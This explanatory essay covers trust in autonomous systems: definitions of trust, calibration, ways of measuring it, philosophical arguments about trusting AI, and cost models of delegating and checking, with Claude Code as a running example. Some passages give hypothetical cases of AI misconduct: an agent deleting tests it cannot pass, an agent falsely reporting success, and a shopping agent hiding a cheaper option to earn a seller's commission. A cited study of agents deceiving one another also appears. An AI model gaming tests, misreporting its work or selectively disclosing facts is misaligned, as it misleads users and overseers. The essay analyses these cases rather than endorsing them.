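# Trust in autonomous systems: how reliability, transparency and accountability affect people's willingness to delegate decisions

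## What trust in a machine means and how it is measured

Research on trust in autonomous systems examines why people hand tasks and decisions to machines whose work they cannot fully check, and why they stop. The field took its main concepts from psychology and management studies. Its early experiments used simulated factory controls and autopilots, and it now also covers driver assistance, medical decision aids and AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages. A central question is whether the freedom people give a machine depends on how well it has performed or on something else, such as habit or convenience.

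Near the end of a working day, a programmer might want Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to move a firm's customer records from an old database to a new one, which would take several hours and hundreds of commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent's original settings require it to ask for approval before every command and file change, so nobody can start a large task and walk away. She can keep those settings and stay at her desk. She can also switch to "auto mode", in which a second automated check blocks commands that look risky and lets the rest run, or turn the permission checks off and go home.

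Her decision illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. She is the trustor, the party who trusts, and the agent is the trustee. The setting she picks determines the agent's autonomy, meaning how much it may do before a person must approve, check or step in. If she stays and clicks "approve" on what the agent proposes, she relies on it. Reliance is the observable act of using or following a system's output, whatever the person feels about it. If she goes home and the commands take effect without her, she delegates. The agent's trustworthiness would justify going home, above all its reliability, which is how often it does such jobs correctly under stated conditions. She cannot see trustworthiness directly, so she forms beliefs about it, called "perceived trustworthiness", from earlier sessions, what colleagues say, and whatever the system shows her of its plans, reasons and past errors. That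 last kind of information is called transparency. Accountability is the arrangement that determines who must explain the loss and bear the consequences if the records are gone in the morning.

### Willingness to be vulnerable

The most widely cited definition of trust comes from management studies and concerns people. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, because it expects the other to do something that matters to it, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Being vulnerable means having something to lose. A programmer who is at ease with an agent only because she reads each command before it runs does not yet trust it in this sense. Mayer and colleagues treat such monitoring as a sign that a person is holding back from the risk. They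 also had in mind a trustee that acts with volition, which a machine may or may not do.

Their model starts with the trustor's beliefs about the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain. A firm may trust a gifted technician with an analysis but not with a call to an important customer. Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do good to this particular trustor, apart from any profit in it, as a mentor may wish to help a protégé. Integrity means that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable, so a party that consistently pursues profit at all costs lacks integrity unless the trustor approves of that principle. A trustee can have two of these qualities and lack the third. An honest and well-meaning mentor who does not know the company may harm a protégé's career by mentioning something to the wrong person. A brilliant and honest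 mentor with no attachment to the protégé may use a confided mistake for the company's benefit.

People also differ in propensity, a stable general readiness to trust others. Propensity matters most before the trustor knows anything about the trustee, and it can decide whether they trust when the evidence is mixed. Mayer and colleagues imagine a manager who treats one employee generously at other people's expense. Whether that employee trusts him, or wonders when she will be the one to lose out, depends partly on her propensity.

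A person can be willing to take a risk without taking it, so the trustor takes on risk only when she acts. She compares her trust, *T*, with the risk she perceives in the situation, *R*, and goes ahead if *T* > *R*. Perceived risk here covers the stakes and the chances of gain and loss that come from anything other than the trustee. For the programmer, it would include whether the old database has a backup. With the same *T*, she might let the agent work on a test copy but not on the live records. Mayer and colleagues give neither quantity a unit, so the inequality describes how a person decides but could not by itself predict a decision.

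The outcome then affects later trust. A manager who hands over a critical task will think better of the employee if it is done well and worse if it is done badly. In the model, the outcome changes trust only by changing beliefs about ability, benevolence and integrity. This makes sense because people can interpret the same failure in several ways. An agent that loses a table of records while moving data looks incompetent. If it also reported that the move had succeeded, the programmer may decide that the problem is something other than ability.

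Much of the paper's value comes from distinguishing trust from related concepts such as cooperation. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. She acts as if she trusted him, but she perceives no risk. A programmer who runs an agent in a sealed test environment, where it can't damage anything, is in a similar position.

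Mayer and colleagues borrow a distinction between confidence and trust from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Someone who leaves the house every morning without a weapon and never considers the alternative has confidence, while someone who sees that another party may disappoint her and chooses to go ahead anyway has trust. The distinction matters for default settings in software. In August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions in auto mode on several of its plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A user who clicked past the notice delegates as much as a programmer who considered the change for ten minutes, but only the programmer has accepted a risk she recognised.

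Predictability is the concept most easily confused with trust, especially trust in machines. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Because his staff can predict this, they will not bring him bad news. An agent that deletes every software test it cannot pass would be just as predictable, but programmers would not leave it unsupervised overnight just because they could predict what it would do.

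### From people to automation

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), applied this literature to machines and defined trust differently, as the attitude that an agent, human or mechanical, will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves her vulnerable. Earlier writers had used the word for beliefs, attitudes, intentions and actions alike. To separate these, Lee and See used a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. For example, the programmer believes that the agent finished its last twelve jobs cleanly, so she feels comfortable with it, decides to let it run overnight, and then does so.

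Lee and See define trust as an attitude, rather than an intention or an act, because other factors also affect whether people use a system. Workload, the effort of setting the system up, perceived risk and the person's confidence in her own skill all affect whether a favourable attitude becomes an intention. A shortage of time or a configuration error can then stop her from acting on that intention. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it. If researchers defined trust as the final act, they would wrongly conclude that this operator did not trust the controller.

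Lee and See describe trust as an attitude based on beliefs about the machine's performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does now and has done in the past. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use falls within what they intended. Lee and See match these with ability, integrity and benevolence, respectively. The match between purpose and benevolence is the loosest because, in their view, automation has no intentions of its own and only embodies those of its designers.

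These beliefs may also form in a different order for machines than for people. Trust between people often begins with observed performance and becomes something like faith much later, while trust in a machine can develop in the reverse order. In one experiment Lee and See describe, operators who had read what a controller was for began with faith in it and learned afterwards how dependable and predictable it was. New users of a coding agent are often in the same position because they have read the product description but have no track record to judge it by. Lee and See add that trust with only one basis tends to be fragile.

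They also point out that distrust can persist because people do not use a system they distrust, and so learn little that could change their minds. This problem is worst for machines that carry out actions. An operator can watch a display that highlights possible targets without acting on it, but can find out how a controller would run a pump only by letting it run the pump. Permission prompts fall between the two because they show the programmer what the agent would do before she decides whether to allow it.

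The two definitions that researchers cite most therefore use the word "trust" for different stages of the same process. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) connects them with the example of a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour but stays on her usual road. This need not mean she is confused or insincere, because her statement is only about the system, while her choice depends on how the system compares with the alternative. The paper therefore calls the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keeps "trust" for the intention that results when a person weighs perceived trustworthiness against perceived risk. It represents perceived trustworthiness as the range of arrival times the driver thinks possible if she follows the system, and perceived risk as the range she thinks possible if she does not.

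This repair is helpful, but it departs from the 1995 model in two ways. Wisniewski and colleagues treat perceived risk as a person's prospects without the machine, which is narrower than what Mayer and colleagues meant. They also compare risk with "perceived trustworthiness" instead of "trust", although the 1995 model treats the two separately. The 1995 text is itself slightly inconsistent, since it calls the willingness to be vulnerable an "attitude" in one place. Still, it is worth keeping the convention that "trust" means this willingness and "perceived trustworthiness" means the opinion of the machine that contributes to it.

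### Matching trust to the machine

Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do "calibration". Trust above the machine's capability is overtrust, and it leads to misuse, in which people rely on automation when they should not. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Trust below the machine's capability is undertrust (Lee and See write "distrust"), and it leads to disuse, in which people reject automation that would have helped them. Some paper-mill operators, for example, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

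Calibration alone is a coarse standard, so Lee and See add resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. If a faulty update reduces the share of jobs an agent completes from 95% to 60%, and a programmer who uses the agent trusts it almost as much as before, her trust has poor resolution. Trust has high functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions, so that she lets the agent write tests but not change who has access to records. It has high temporal specificity when it adjusts to changes in the machine or its circumstances as they happen.

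Specificity matters because an agent's reliability can vary by task. Suppose the agent gets 99 of 100 text edits right but only 60 of 100 database changes, and nine in ten jobs are edits. Its overall success rate is then about 95%. A programmer who expects it to succeed 95% of the time on any job is almost exactly right on average, but she badly overtrusts it on database changes, where a mistake could lose the customer records.

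Wisniewski and colleagues object that even a perfectly accurate opinion of the machine does not guarantee a sound decision. In their example, a driver may judge the navigation system accurately and still follow it when she should not, because she underrates her own knowledge of the roads. They would call a decision appropriate when the person chooses the option that actually has the better prospects, whether that means using the machine or not.

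Recent experimenters tend to measure reliance one decision at a time. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice. They define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice, and they regard reliance as appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. By that standard, a person who accepts everything from a very accurate system hasn't shown that she can tell right advice from wrong, even if her results are good.

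That seems to describe her judgment correctly but judge her conduct too harshly. If the agent is right 95 times in 100, she would be right 80 times alone, and she cannot tell which five of its answers are wrong, then her best policy is to accept them all, even though this produces five cases of over-reliance. Lee and See accept that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate despite some wrong outcomes. Researchers have not settled what counts as appropriate reliance, and Raees and Papangelis sort their 22 studies under three different views of it.

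### Asking, watching, and asking about accuracy

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) identifies thirty measures of trust in use and matches each to the part of the Mayer model it captures. Some are physiological, such as heart rate or the skin's electrical response, but most researchers give people a questionnaire, watch what they do, or ask how accurate they think the system is.

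The best-known questionnaire has twelve statements, such as "The system is deceptive", "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable", which people rate from 1 to 7. Even more often, researchers write their own questionnaire, which is frequently a single question about how much the person trusts the system. The answers mostly reflect people's opinions of the machine, and sometimes also their intentions.

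McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the twelve-item scale on 270 Americans. Each participant read a short description of a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical diagnosis app that had performed well or badly. The medical app's average score was 4.66 when it had performed well and 2.66 when it had performed badly, so the scale is sensitive to a system's record. Scores also correlated closely with participants' stated intention to follow the system. But participants only rated their intention and never used the systems, so the study doesn't show whether people with higher scores would actually follow them.

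Behavioural measures start at the other end. Researchers record how often people accept a system's recommendations, hand a task over to it, double-check its work or take back control. For numerical judgments there is a finer instrument, the weight of advice, which Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, explain. A person makes a first estimate *A*, sees the machine's recommendation *R*, and gives a second estimate *B*. The weight of advice is

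(*B* − *A*) / (*R* − *A*).

Someone who first guesses 40, sees a recommendation of 60 and settles on 50 has moved halfway toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it fully. Studies typically report averages near 0.3. Love and colleagues point out that such an average can mislead, because a person who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and adopts it fully on the other 30% also averages 0.3 without ever compromising.

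Another behavioural measure uses real money. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports a version in which a participant receives 100 points, which convert into a cash bonus, and may send any number of them to an AI system. The experimenters triple the points sent, and the AI decides how many to return. Participants know that the AI aims to maximise its own points. The measure is the number of points sent, and it comes close to what Mayer and colleagues meant by trust, since the participant can lose money and has no control over the AI.

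Even so, Kohn and colleagues class measures like these as risk taking, which can result from trust but is distinct from it, because other things also affect behaviour. For example, a busy operator may leave the automation running because she has no attention to spare. They regard actively handing a task to the machine as a stronger sign of trust than leaving it running.

The remaining approach is to ask people how often they think the system is right. This measures a belief about performance, close to what Mayer calls ability, and Kohn and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of trust on its own. But unlike a 5 on a seven-point trust scale, the answer can be compared directly with the machine's record. If the programmer says 90% and the logs show 97%, she underestimates the agent by seven percentage points.

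The same person can score high on one measure of trust and low on another. The programmer might estimate that the agent gets 97% of commands right, tick 6 out of 7 for "I am wary of the system" because of what the other 3% could do to the records, and approve every command anyway because the work is due tomorrow. All three responses are accurate, but they measure different links in the chain from belief to action, and different factors affect each link.

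People sometimes rely on systems they don't fully trust, or trust sources they seldom use. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained that AI systems hallucinate, reason shallowly and are bad at mathematics, but used them anyway. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option", one explained. The students had high trust in human experts but relied on them little, partly because of the social barriers to asking. Lee and See cite a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' reliance on it more in a familiar city, where they could use their own knowledge instead, than in an unfamiliar one.

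The gap between self-reported trust and behaviour varies from study to study. Love and colleagues mention one study that found a strong relation between the two. In another, people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match their use of it, and in a third, self-reported trust in a chatbot differed so much from behaviour that the researchers coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox". *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* is probably right that trust and reliance generally correlate, but with a strength that varies widely. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that a reliance count also hides differences between people, since two users can make the same choice when only one of them thinks well of the machine.

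Approval rates show how hard it is to measure trust. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. This is probably because people read plans but approve commands with little scrutiny, rather than because they trust the agent far more with commands than with plans. The company also paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study in which one prompt, partway through, showed a plainly dangerous command. They caught it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The decline might reflect growing trust or only fatigue, and approval counts cannot distinguish between them. The testers were also working in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They had little to lose by approving, so their approvals are poor evidence of trust in the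 sense Mayer and colleagues gave the word.

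## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, but they apply the definition only to a relationship with a party "perceived to act and react with volition toward the trustor". People don't perceive a thermostat that way. A passenger in a driverless car may say that the car "decided" to brake without quite meaning it. A programmer whose coding agent apologises for an error and proposes a new plan may find it hard not to describe the agent as a party that acts and reacts. Because the 1995 definition depends on how a person perceives the machine, the same agent could be a possible trustee for the programmer and only a tool for her colleague.

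Philosophers have mostly asked whether such perceptions are mistaken. Their dispute reached policy in 2019, when an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, called the idea "conceptual nonsense", saying that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting!*, point out that this differs from calling AI untrustworthy. A person who means us harm is untrustworthy, but it still makes sense to ask whether she deserves trust. On Metzinger's view, that question makes no sense when asked about a machine.

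### The argument for mere reliance

This view draws on a distinction between trust and reliance that goes back to Baier (1986). *Trust and Antitrust* argues that to trust someone is to depend on their good will. Baier imagines shoppers who learn that someone has deliberately poisoned food at their local shop. They may keep relying on the shop because they have nowhere else to go, and they may expect guards to deter the poisoner, but they have lost their trust. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, depended only on those habits, so if he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but would not have let them down.

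Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applies the distinction to AI. Put in steps, his argument runs:

1. A trustee can betray the person who trusts it, while a thing on which she merely relies can only disappoint her.
2. Only a party that acts out of good will toward her, or that bears responsibility for keeping a commitment to her, can betray her.
3. AI systems feel nothing toward anyone, and nobody can hold them responsible for what they do.
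4. So people can rely on AI systems but cannot properly trust them.

Ryan concedes that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. That would be enough for trust on what he calls the "rational" account, in which trusting someone means predicting how they will behave. He argues that prediction is only reliance, and borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and plan around it, but it would be strange to say that they trust him.

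The example works, but perhaps for a different reason. The employer's staff withhold trust because they know his motives are bad. A lift has no motives, and the employer's case doesn't show that having none rules out trust in the same way as having bad ones.

### Does the argument hold?

The link between trust and betrayal is weaker than many philosophers assume. Baier wrote that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes later writers for dropping the middle option. A goalkeeper who trusts a defender to cover the near post may feel let down if the defender fails, but hardly betrayed. An author who misses an agreed deadline lets the journal's editor down, but betrays him only if she sends the article to a rival, because betrayal requires a breach of loyalty. If that is right, a machine's inability to betray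 anyone does not prove that nobody can trust it.

Ryan could fall back on saying that machines cannot let people down either, but that seems harder to support. The defender let the goalkeeper down by not doing what he was supposed to do, and a coding agent is also supposed to do certain things. But *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* defines trusting someone as making oneself reliant on them within a joint enterprise, and it isn't obvious that a programmer and her agent have one, since perhaps only she has an enterprise and the agent is part of her equipment.

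Good will is also too narrow a requirement. The philosopher Onora O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting good will from her. Katherine Hawley proposed commitment instead, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example. Someone who depends on a friend to turn up with lunch is merely relying on her. But if the friend has described her plans for the next day's lunch and heard how much he is looking forward to it, she has made a commitment and owes him an apology if she arrives with nothing. Commitment suits software better than good will does, since products come with descriptions of what they will do. But the company that wrote the description would owe the apology if the software failed to match it.

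The remaining claim is that machines have neither feelings nor responsibility, which is plainly true of a thermostat. Ryan restricts his argument to "narrow" AI, systems built for specific tasks, and in 2020 he could call anything more general speculative. An agent that both writes code and books flights doesn't fit that restriction well. One of his examples is also dated. He cites a thought experiment by Herman Tavani, in which a robot chauffeur refuses to run a red light even though Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to a hospital. Tavani feels let down but thinks it unfair to speak of betrayal, because the robot's code left it no alternative. But developers don't write a rule for each choice a language-model agent makes, and such agents sometimes act against their developers' intentions.

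*Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents that deceive one another, gives a practical reason to describe such agents in terms of goals. An observer who infers an agent's goal from the first half of its run can predict the second half far better than one who doesn't. The paper rightly makes no claim about mental states, since having a goal in this predictive sense is very different from caring about the user. Ryan's premise about feeling seems safe for now, because overturning it would take a different kind of evidence from successful prediction.

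Even if every premise held, the conclusion would only be about when trust is fitting, and people can have attitudes that do not fit their objects. Someone who fears a harmless spider is really afraid. Likewise, a user who believes that her agent cares about her really does trust it, though she is mistaken to do so. Ryan accepts this and calls it misplaced trust. Tallant's *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't* makes a similar point in its title. Experiments may therefore measure real trust in a machine, whether or not the machine deserves it.

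### Trust as no longer asking

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a kind of trust that does not require the trusted thing to have motives. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. A beginner halfway up a climbing wall relies on her rope to keep her alive, but she keeps worrying even if she knows that modern ropes do not break in normal use. One trainer has such climbers jump off just above their last anchor point repeatedly, until falling bores them. On Nguyen's account, the climber trusts the rope only once she has stopped thinking about it.

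Trust of this kind allows for some doubt. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher who studies how often memory fails, including her own, but still trusts her memory and never questions what she remembers having for breakfast. A programmer could likewise read every published evaluation of her agent's errors and still run each command without checking it.

Nguyen also explains why people speak of being betrayed by objects. A collapsing bookshelf is annoying, but a driver whose steering fails on the road feels betrayed because she had been using the car almost as part of herself, much as she uses her memory. He doesn't claim that the car has wronged her, and he means his account to supplement accounts of trust between agents, not replace them. *Caveat usor* (2023) takes a similar middle position, arguing that some forms of trust require motives that current AI systems lack, but that unquestioning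 trust does not.

Ryan could accept most of this and object only to the word "trust". Nguyen's account also doesn't fit the 1995 definition well, because a trustor in that model recognises the risk she is taking, while Nguyen's climber has put it out of mind. The account also doesn't help anyone decide when to stop asking questions. In an essay in the New Statesman (2021), Nguyen describes the shopping list he shares with his spouse. He buys whatever is on it, and half the time he cannot remember which of them added an item. This saves a great deal of thought, and he calls such open access to one's decisions both efficient and dangerous.

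### The people behind the machine

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg thinks people who feel betrayed by a broken iPhone are really angry with the company that made it. Ryan takes the same view of the auction site eBay. Its users rely on the website to work and on its algorithms to suggest products, but they trust only the company and its staff to protect them from fraud. Ryan worries that calling AI trustworthy would let its makers shift responsibility onto it. If a fault in an automated car's decision-making caused a crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to deny responsibility on the grounds that the car acts on its own.

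Nguyen has two objections to tracing all such trust back to makers. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope cares how people have treated it since it was made, not what the manufacturer intended. And the makers of systems that learn often do not understand what they have built. Both points seem right, and they show that trust in the maker cannot replace an assessment of the machine, since a well-meaning company can release an unreliable agent. Assessing the machine's reliability is not enough either, because a reliable agent can serve its maker's interests at the user's expense.

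In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), all researchers at Google or Google DeepMind, consider both the assistant and its developers. They argue that for a user's trust in an assistant to be justified, the assistant must be able to do what it is supposed to do and be aligned with her values and interests. Its developers must have the skill to build such an assistant, and the motives and commitments to align it with her. "Alignment" here covers both benevolence and integrity from the 1995 model.

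They agree with Ryan that a machine cannot truly betray anyone, but they still speak of trust because an assistant's behaviour is uncertain and uncertainty is part of every trust relationship. This is not a strong argument, since the weather is uncertain too, and a farmer who depends on rain does not trust it. But the conditions don't depend on this argument, and someone who prefers to say "reliance" could adopt them unchanged.

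### Saying what the machine is trusted to do

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reserve the word "trust" for automation to which the user attributes intent, and call other cases reliance. They treat trust as always being in a contract, which is a stated or implied behaviour that the user expects. They define trust and trustworthiness without reference to the model's motives. A person trusts a model to keep a contract if she believes it can and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can in fact keep it.

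A person can trust a model without expecting it to be accurate overall. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, but is much more accurate for some groups of applicants than for others. A loan officer who knows which groups it judges accurately can trust it for those applicants and ignore it for the rest.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts a model because its interface looks expensive would still trust it if its predictions got worse, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. This standard is stricter than asking whether trust matches capability, because the two could match by luck. Researchers could test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model better or worse, and measuring it again. A larger change in trust would indicate that more of it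 was warranted.

On this account, trust in the developer is trust between people "by proxy", and the model excludes it. This keeps the definitions simple, but it means they protect a user only if someone has thought to write down the right contract.

### An accurate agent on commission

Suppose a shopper asks an agent for a dishwasher that is 45 centimetres wide, has at least four stars from reviewers and costs less than $600. Twenty models qualify. The agent buys one for $580 and truthfully reports that it meets all her requirements. It doesn't mention that an equally good machine was available for $520, or that the seller of the $580 one pays the agent's maker an 8% commission. The shopper has paid $60 more than she needed to. If the agent handles a hundred requests this way, it will still score 100% for meeting shoppers' stated requirements.

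If an agent leaves a cheaper dishwasher out of its report to a shopper, that isn't a failure of reliability. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that selective disclosure can change what a person decides even when every disclosed fact is true. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) defines an honest act as one that gives the other party real reason to trust the speaker to cooperate in the purpose of what they are doing. That definition would count against the agent, because the purpose here is to find the shopper a good dishwasher, and the omission gives her reason for distrust even if the rest of the report is true.

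Ryan would presumably say that the buyer relied on the agent and that its maker betrayed her. On Nguyen's account, she had stopped questioning the agent, which let the seller influence her decisions. In Jacovi's terms, the agent kept the contract "buy something that meets my requirements" but broke the unwritten contract "choose among those machines in my interest", which she took for granted. These accounts differ on whether she trusted the agent, but on all three, its record of accuracy would not have warned her.

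The log may have measured accuracy against the wrong standard. A good test would be to show the agent the same offers twice, changing only which seller pays a commission, and count how often its choice follows the commission. The shopper can't run this test because she doesn't know who pays, and the maker could sign a new commission deal the week after the agent passed. Whether the maker will do so depends on its incentives and commitments, and no one can determine that from a record of the agent's past purchases.

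How much this matters depends on the agent's discretion. Baier analyses trust as entrusting, in which one person lets another help care for something she values, with some freedom in how to do it. A thermostat has no such freedom, so its owner can judge it by the temperature of the room. The shopping agent could choose among twenty dishwashers that met the shopper's requirements, and the commission affected only which of those it chose. The more she leaves to the agent's discretion, the less she learns by checking whether it met her stated requirements.

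The shopper does not have to count on the maker's good will. Baier's shoppers could still rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. If the shopper pays a subscription and the maker takes nothing from sellers, the maker has a reason to build an agent that finds the $520 machine, because it wants to keep her as a customer. A law against hidden commissions would also help if auditors could read the maker's accounts. Manzini and colleagues expect evidence of outside oversight to reduce the need for trust. Either arrangement would give her a reason to delegate that she would not get from another hundred accurate purchases.

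## Formal models of when to delegate and how trust should follow performance

If the programmer is satisfied that her agent's maker has no reason to work against her, how much she should delegate depends on how often the agent is right, how often she would be right herself, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much effort it takes to check the agent's work.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent gets a job right, and *q* the probability that she does. An error that nobody catches costs *L*. Doing the job herself costs *c* in effort. Checking the agent's work costs *k* and catches a share *d* of its errors. Her expected cost per job is

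- (1 − *p*)*L* if she delegates without checking,
- (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* + *k* if she delegates and checks,
- (1 − *q*)*L* + *c* if she does it herself.

Say the jobs are small corrections to customer records. She gets 90% of them right, and each takes $3 of her time. Checking one takes $2 of her time and catches 80% of the agent's errors. The expected costs, in dollars per job, are then:

| Agent's accuracy | Cost of a mistake | Delegate unchecked | Delegate and check | Do it herself |
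|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 13.00 |
| 98% | 100 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 13.00 |
| 98% | 1,000 | 20.00 | 6.00 | 103.00 |

Suppose a check costs $2 and catches 80% of an agent's mistakes. If a mistake costs $100, a user should check an agent that is right 95% of the time but not one that is right 98% of the time, because each check would then prevent only $1.60 of expected loss. In general, checking is worthwhile while (1 − *p*)*dL* is greater than *k*, where *p* is the agent's accuracy, *d* is the share of mistakes a check catches, *L* is the loss from a mistake and *k* is the cost of a check. With these numbers, the user should stop checking when accuracy reaches 97.5%, or 99.75% if a mistake costs $1,000. At 98% accuracy, the user should therefore leave the agent alone with records where a mistake costs $100 but check everything it does to records where a mistake costs $1,000.

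Doing the job herself is the worst option in every row. She would have reason to take the work back only if the agent's accuracy fell below 45%. That figure is too low, because the rule assumes that fixing an error she has caught takes no effort. If she has to redo the job, with her usual effort and 90% accuracy, the figure rises to about 64%, while the point at which she should stop checking hardly changes.

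The comparison of *p* with *q* resembles one that Lee and Moray observed in operators of a simulated plant, who weighed their trust in a controller against their confidence in themselves. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives an earlier expected-value criterion that uses separate rates of misses and false alarms instead of a single accuracy figure. This is better for any task where one kind of error does more harm than the other. For example, a smoke detector that misses a fire could have the same accuracy as one that goes off for burnt toast, but the missed fire is more dangerous.

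Expected cost also treats a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million the same as a certain loss of $100, even though a small firm might survive only the $100 loss. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety violations out of its overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have an excellent average.

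### Whose loss counts

The rule doesn't specify whose loss *L* is, so a more accurate agent can leave a firm worse off even when nobody reasons badly. Suppose each mistake costs the programmer $100 and her employer $1,000. An update raises the agent's accuracy from 97.4% to 97.6%, which is above her threshold for delegating without checking but below her employer's. She stops checking and saves herself 8 cents a job, while her employer's expected cost rises from $7.20 a job to $24.

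*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds the same effect in a more general model. The worker has the same three options, but she also chooses how thoroughly to check, and she redoes any job in which she finds an error. Her behaviour changes suddenly because her payoff is linear in the share of work she delegates, so except in ties she does best by delegating everything or nothing. Adding a cost that grows with the square of that share makes the change gradual, but over-delegation remains. A worker who overestimates the AI over-delegates more. A worker who underestimates it does more by hand, which reduces both the institution's gains and its losses from AI.

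To show how an institution might estimate such quantities, Huang and colleagues use records of a clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it matched the experts' on all 14 possible conditions. By this standard, the clinician was correct on 17 cases alone and 15 with the AI, while the AI alone was correct on 14. The clinician spent about a third less time per case when using the AI. In the model, these figures imply that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. But that estimate depends on the one-case difference between the clinician's score with the AI and the AI's own score, so the example illustrates the method but provides almost no evidence about clinicians.

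Checking an agent's work can waste money if the checks catch few mistakes. The paid testers in Anthropic's coding study caught a dangerous command 13.6% of the time. If the programmer's checks were no better, checking a 95% accurate agent would cost her $6.32 a job when a mistake costs $100, compared with $5 for not checking. If a mistake cost $1,000, checking would again save money, but only about a tenth of the expected loss. She would do better to find a more effective check than to do more of the same checking.

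### What one failure should do to a belief

The programmer doesn't know *p*, so she has to estimate it from the agent's record. The standard method, beta-binomial updating, represents her opinion as a count of successes and failures. If she starts with the equivalent of 8 successes and 2 failures, her estimate is 8/10, or 0.80. One more failure would lower it to 8/11, about 0.73, while one more success instead would raise it to 9/11, about 0.82.

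The failure moves her estimate four times as far as the success would have, although she gives both the same weight. She expected a success, so she learns little from one. A failure moves her estimate further than a success does for any machine she believes is right more than half the time. So if people lose more trust after an error than they gain after a success, that alone doesn't show that they overreact to errors.

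Someone who really does overreact might count each failure double, and her estimate would fall to 8/12, about 0.67. Someone who updates at half the normal rate would fall only to about 0.76, which may look just as unreasonable. But the slow updater does much better in the long run, because she discounts successes and failures equally and so eventually reaches the right estimate. If the agent's true accuracy is 98%, the estimate of the person who counts failures double settles at 0.98/(0.98 + 2 × 0.02), or about 0.96. If a mistake costs $100, she will go on checking forever, because her estimate never reaches the 0.975 needed to stop. Starting from 8 and 2, a person who updates at the full rate could expect to stop checking after about 350 jobs, and the slow updater after about 700.

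Real people may not fit any of these patterns. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), for instance, distinguishes whether people revise a belief about an AI system from how much they revise it.

### How long a clean record has to be

Those 350 jobs depend on the opinion the programmer started with, and her employer may want evidence that doesn't. If the agent's true error rate were *e*, the probability of *n* jobs in a row without an error would be (1 − *e*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *e*, the employer needs enough consecutive error-free jobs to bring that probability down to 5%. This takes 119 jobs for an error rate of 2.5% and 1,197 for 0.25%.

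Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three, which gives 3/*e*, or 120 and 1,200. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* applies it to trials in which no patient had a particular side effect, and warns that the drug may still cause it. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require the rule for such cases.

The programmer could stop checking at these two error rates when a mistake costs $100 and $1,000, respectively. A tenfold increase in the cost of a mistake therefore means she needs ten times as much evidence. A single error in the record raises the requirement for $100 mistakes from about 120 jobs to about 190.

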